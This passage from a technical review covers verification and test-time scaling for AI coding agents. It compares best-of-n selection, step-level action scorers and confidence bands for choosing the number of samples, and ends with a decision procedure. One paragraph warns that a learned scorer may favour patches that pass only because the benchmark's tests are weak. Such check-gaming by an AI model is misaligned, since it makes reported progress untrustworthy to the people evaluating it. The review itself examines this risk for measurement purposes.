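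Results also depend on the kind of check. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) compared ways of choosing among 16 rollouts from each of two models. Best-of-16 solved 40.6% and 54.2% of tasks when an agent studied the code and wrote criteria for scoring patches, compared with 33.6% and 49.0% when an agent wrote tests instead. *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026) selected among 32 rollouts and gained up to 7.9% for its smaller models and 4.5% for its largest, but results stayed well below coverage.

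Sampling full rollouts takes a lot of compute, and checking a rollout partway through can be a better use of it. In *SWE-VERIFIER*, Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to score each action an agent proposes. If the score is low, the agent proposes alternatives and takes the best one. The agent did this on fewer than 4% of steps. The table gives the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved and the cost relative to one ordinary rollout.

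| Method | MiniMax-M2.7 solved | Cost | DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rollout | 75.5% | 1.00 | 72.6% | 1.00 |
| Judge picks one of three rollouts | 75.9% | 3.50 | 74.3% | 4.19 |
| Scorer checks selected steps | 77.2% | 1.09 | 74.3% | 1.13 |
| Perfect choice among three rollouts | 82.2% | 3.00 | 80.6% | 3.00 |

The judge achieved only 6% of the possible gain on MiniMax and 21% on DeepSeek, so a better judge would help much more than a fourth rollout. Checking selected steps did at least as well at about a third of the cost or less, although Zou and colleagues counted the small scorer as free to run. The cost difference is much clearer than the accuracy differences, which are close to the variation between runs.

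All these results depend on the benchmark's tests. If up to a fifth of passing patches are wrong, a gain of one or two points may not mean that more issues were fixed. A scorer trained to predict the test results may also learn to favour patches that pass only because the tests are weak.

### Certifying the curve before choosing n

The highest point on a measured curve is partly due to luck, so choosing n safely requires a confidence band that covers the whole curve at once rather than a separate interval at each n. *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (Sarkar and Baichoo, 2026) describes a method for this that needs relatively few labels.

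1. Visit every question in a fixed benchmark and draw a fresh series of answers to each, up to the largest n of interest.
2. Label an answer only if it scores higher than all earlier ones in its series, since only then does the selected answer change. Without ties, the j-th answer does this with probability 1/j, so a series of 64 needs about 4.7 labels on average.
3. Repeat the round, then count how often the two selected answers to the same question differ in correctness. These disagreements measure the random variation that remains once the questions are fixed.
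4. Continue in pairs of rounds until the band is narrow enough at every n, and shorten the series once the largest values of n are settled.

Visiting every question equally often removes the variance caused by differences in question difficulty, which is about three quarters of the total at n = 64. On 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge and reasoning benchmark, the method needed 79,133 answers for a 95% band of ±3.1 points up to n = 64. A standard fixed design would need 192,000.

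The method also works for a program that returns the first accepted answer, and each series then needs at most one label, for the answer returned. The share of tasks with a false positive can have its own band, which is useful when wrong answers cause harm.

Engineers can use a band this wide to rule out a large mistake, but not to fine-tune n. Choosing the n with the highest lower limit guarantees an accuracy within 6.25 points of the best, but on most of Sarkar and Baichoo's stored data, accuracy was already within 3.1 points of its best by n = 10. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) offers an alternative for engineers who compare many kinds of settings. They assign a weight to each setting in advance, inspect the validation results as often as they like, and then report a bound on the error and cost of the setting they choose.

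### A decision procedure

1. Decide how many correct answers one false positive would cancel out. This is the cost ratio c.
2. Draw about 32 answers to each of a representative set of tasks. Label them with a check stricter than the verifier, and estimate p, τ and f separately for each recognizable type of task.
3. For each type, compare p with cf/(τ + cf). If p is clearly lower for every task of that type, send those tasks to a stronger model or a person. If easy and hard tasks can't be separated, calculate net value at n = 1, 2, 4 and so on, and use the smallest n close to the peak.
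4. If false positives are what keeps n small, improve the verifier first, preferably with a different kind of check. Pay for repeated verdicts only if the pilot shows that they raise τ by a larger factor than f.
5. If accepted answers are reliable but many tasks remain unsolved, draw more samples while coverage is still rising. Once it levels off, try a model that succeeds on different tasks.
6. With a proof checker, have someone review the formal statement, then let the cost of compute set the limit on attempts.
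7. Test the chosen n on new tasks, and measure f again whenever the model, the verifier or the mix of tasks changes.
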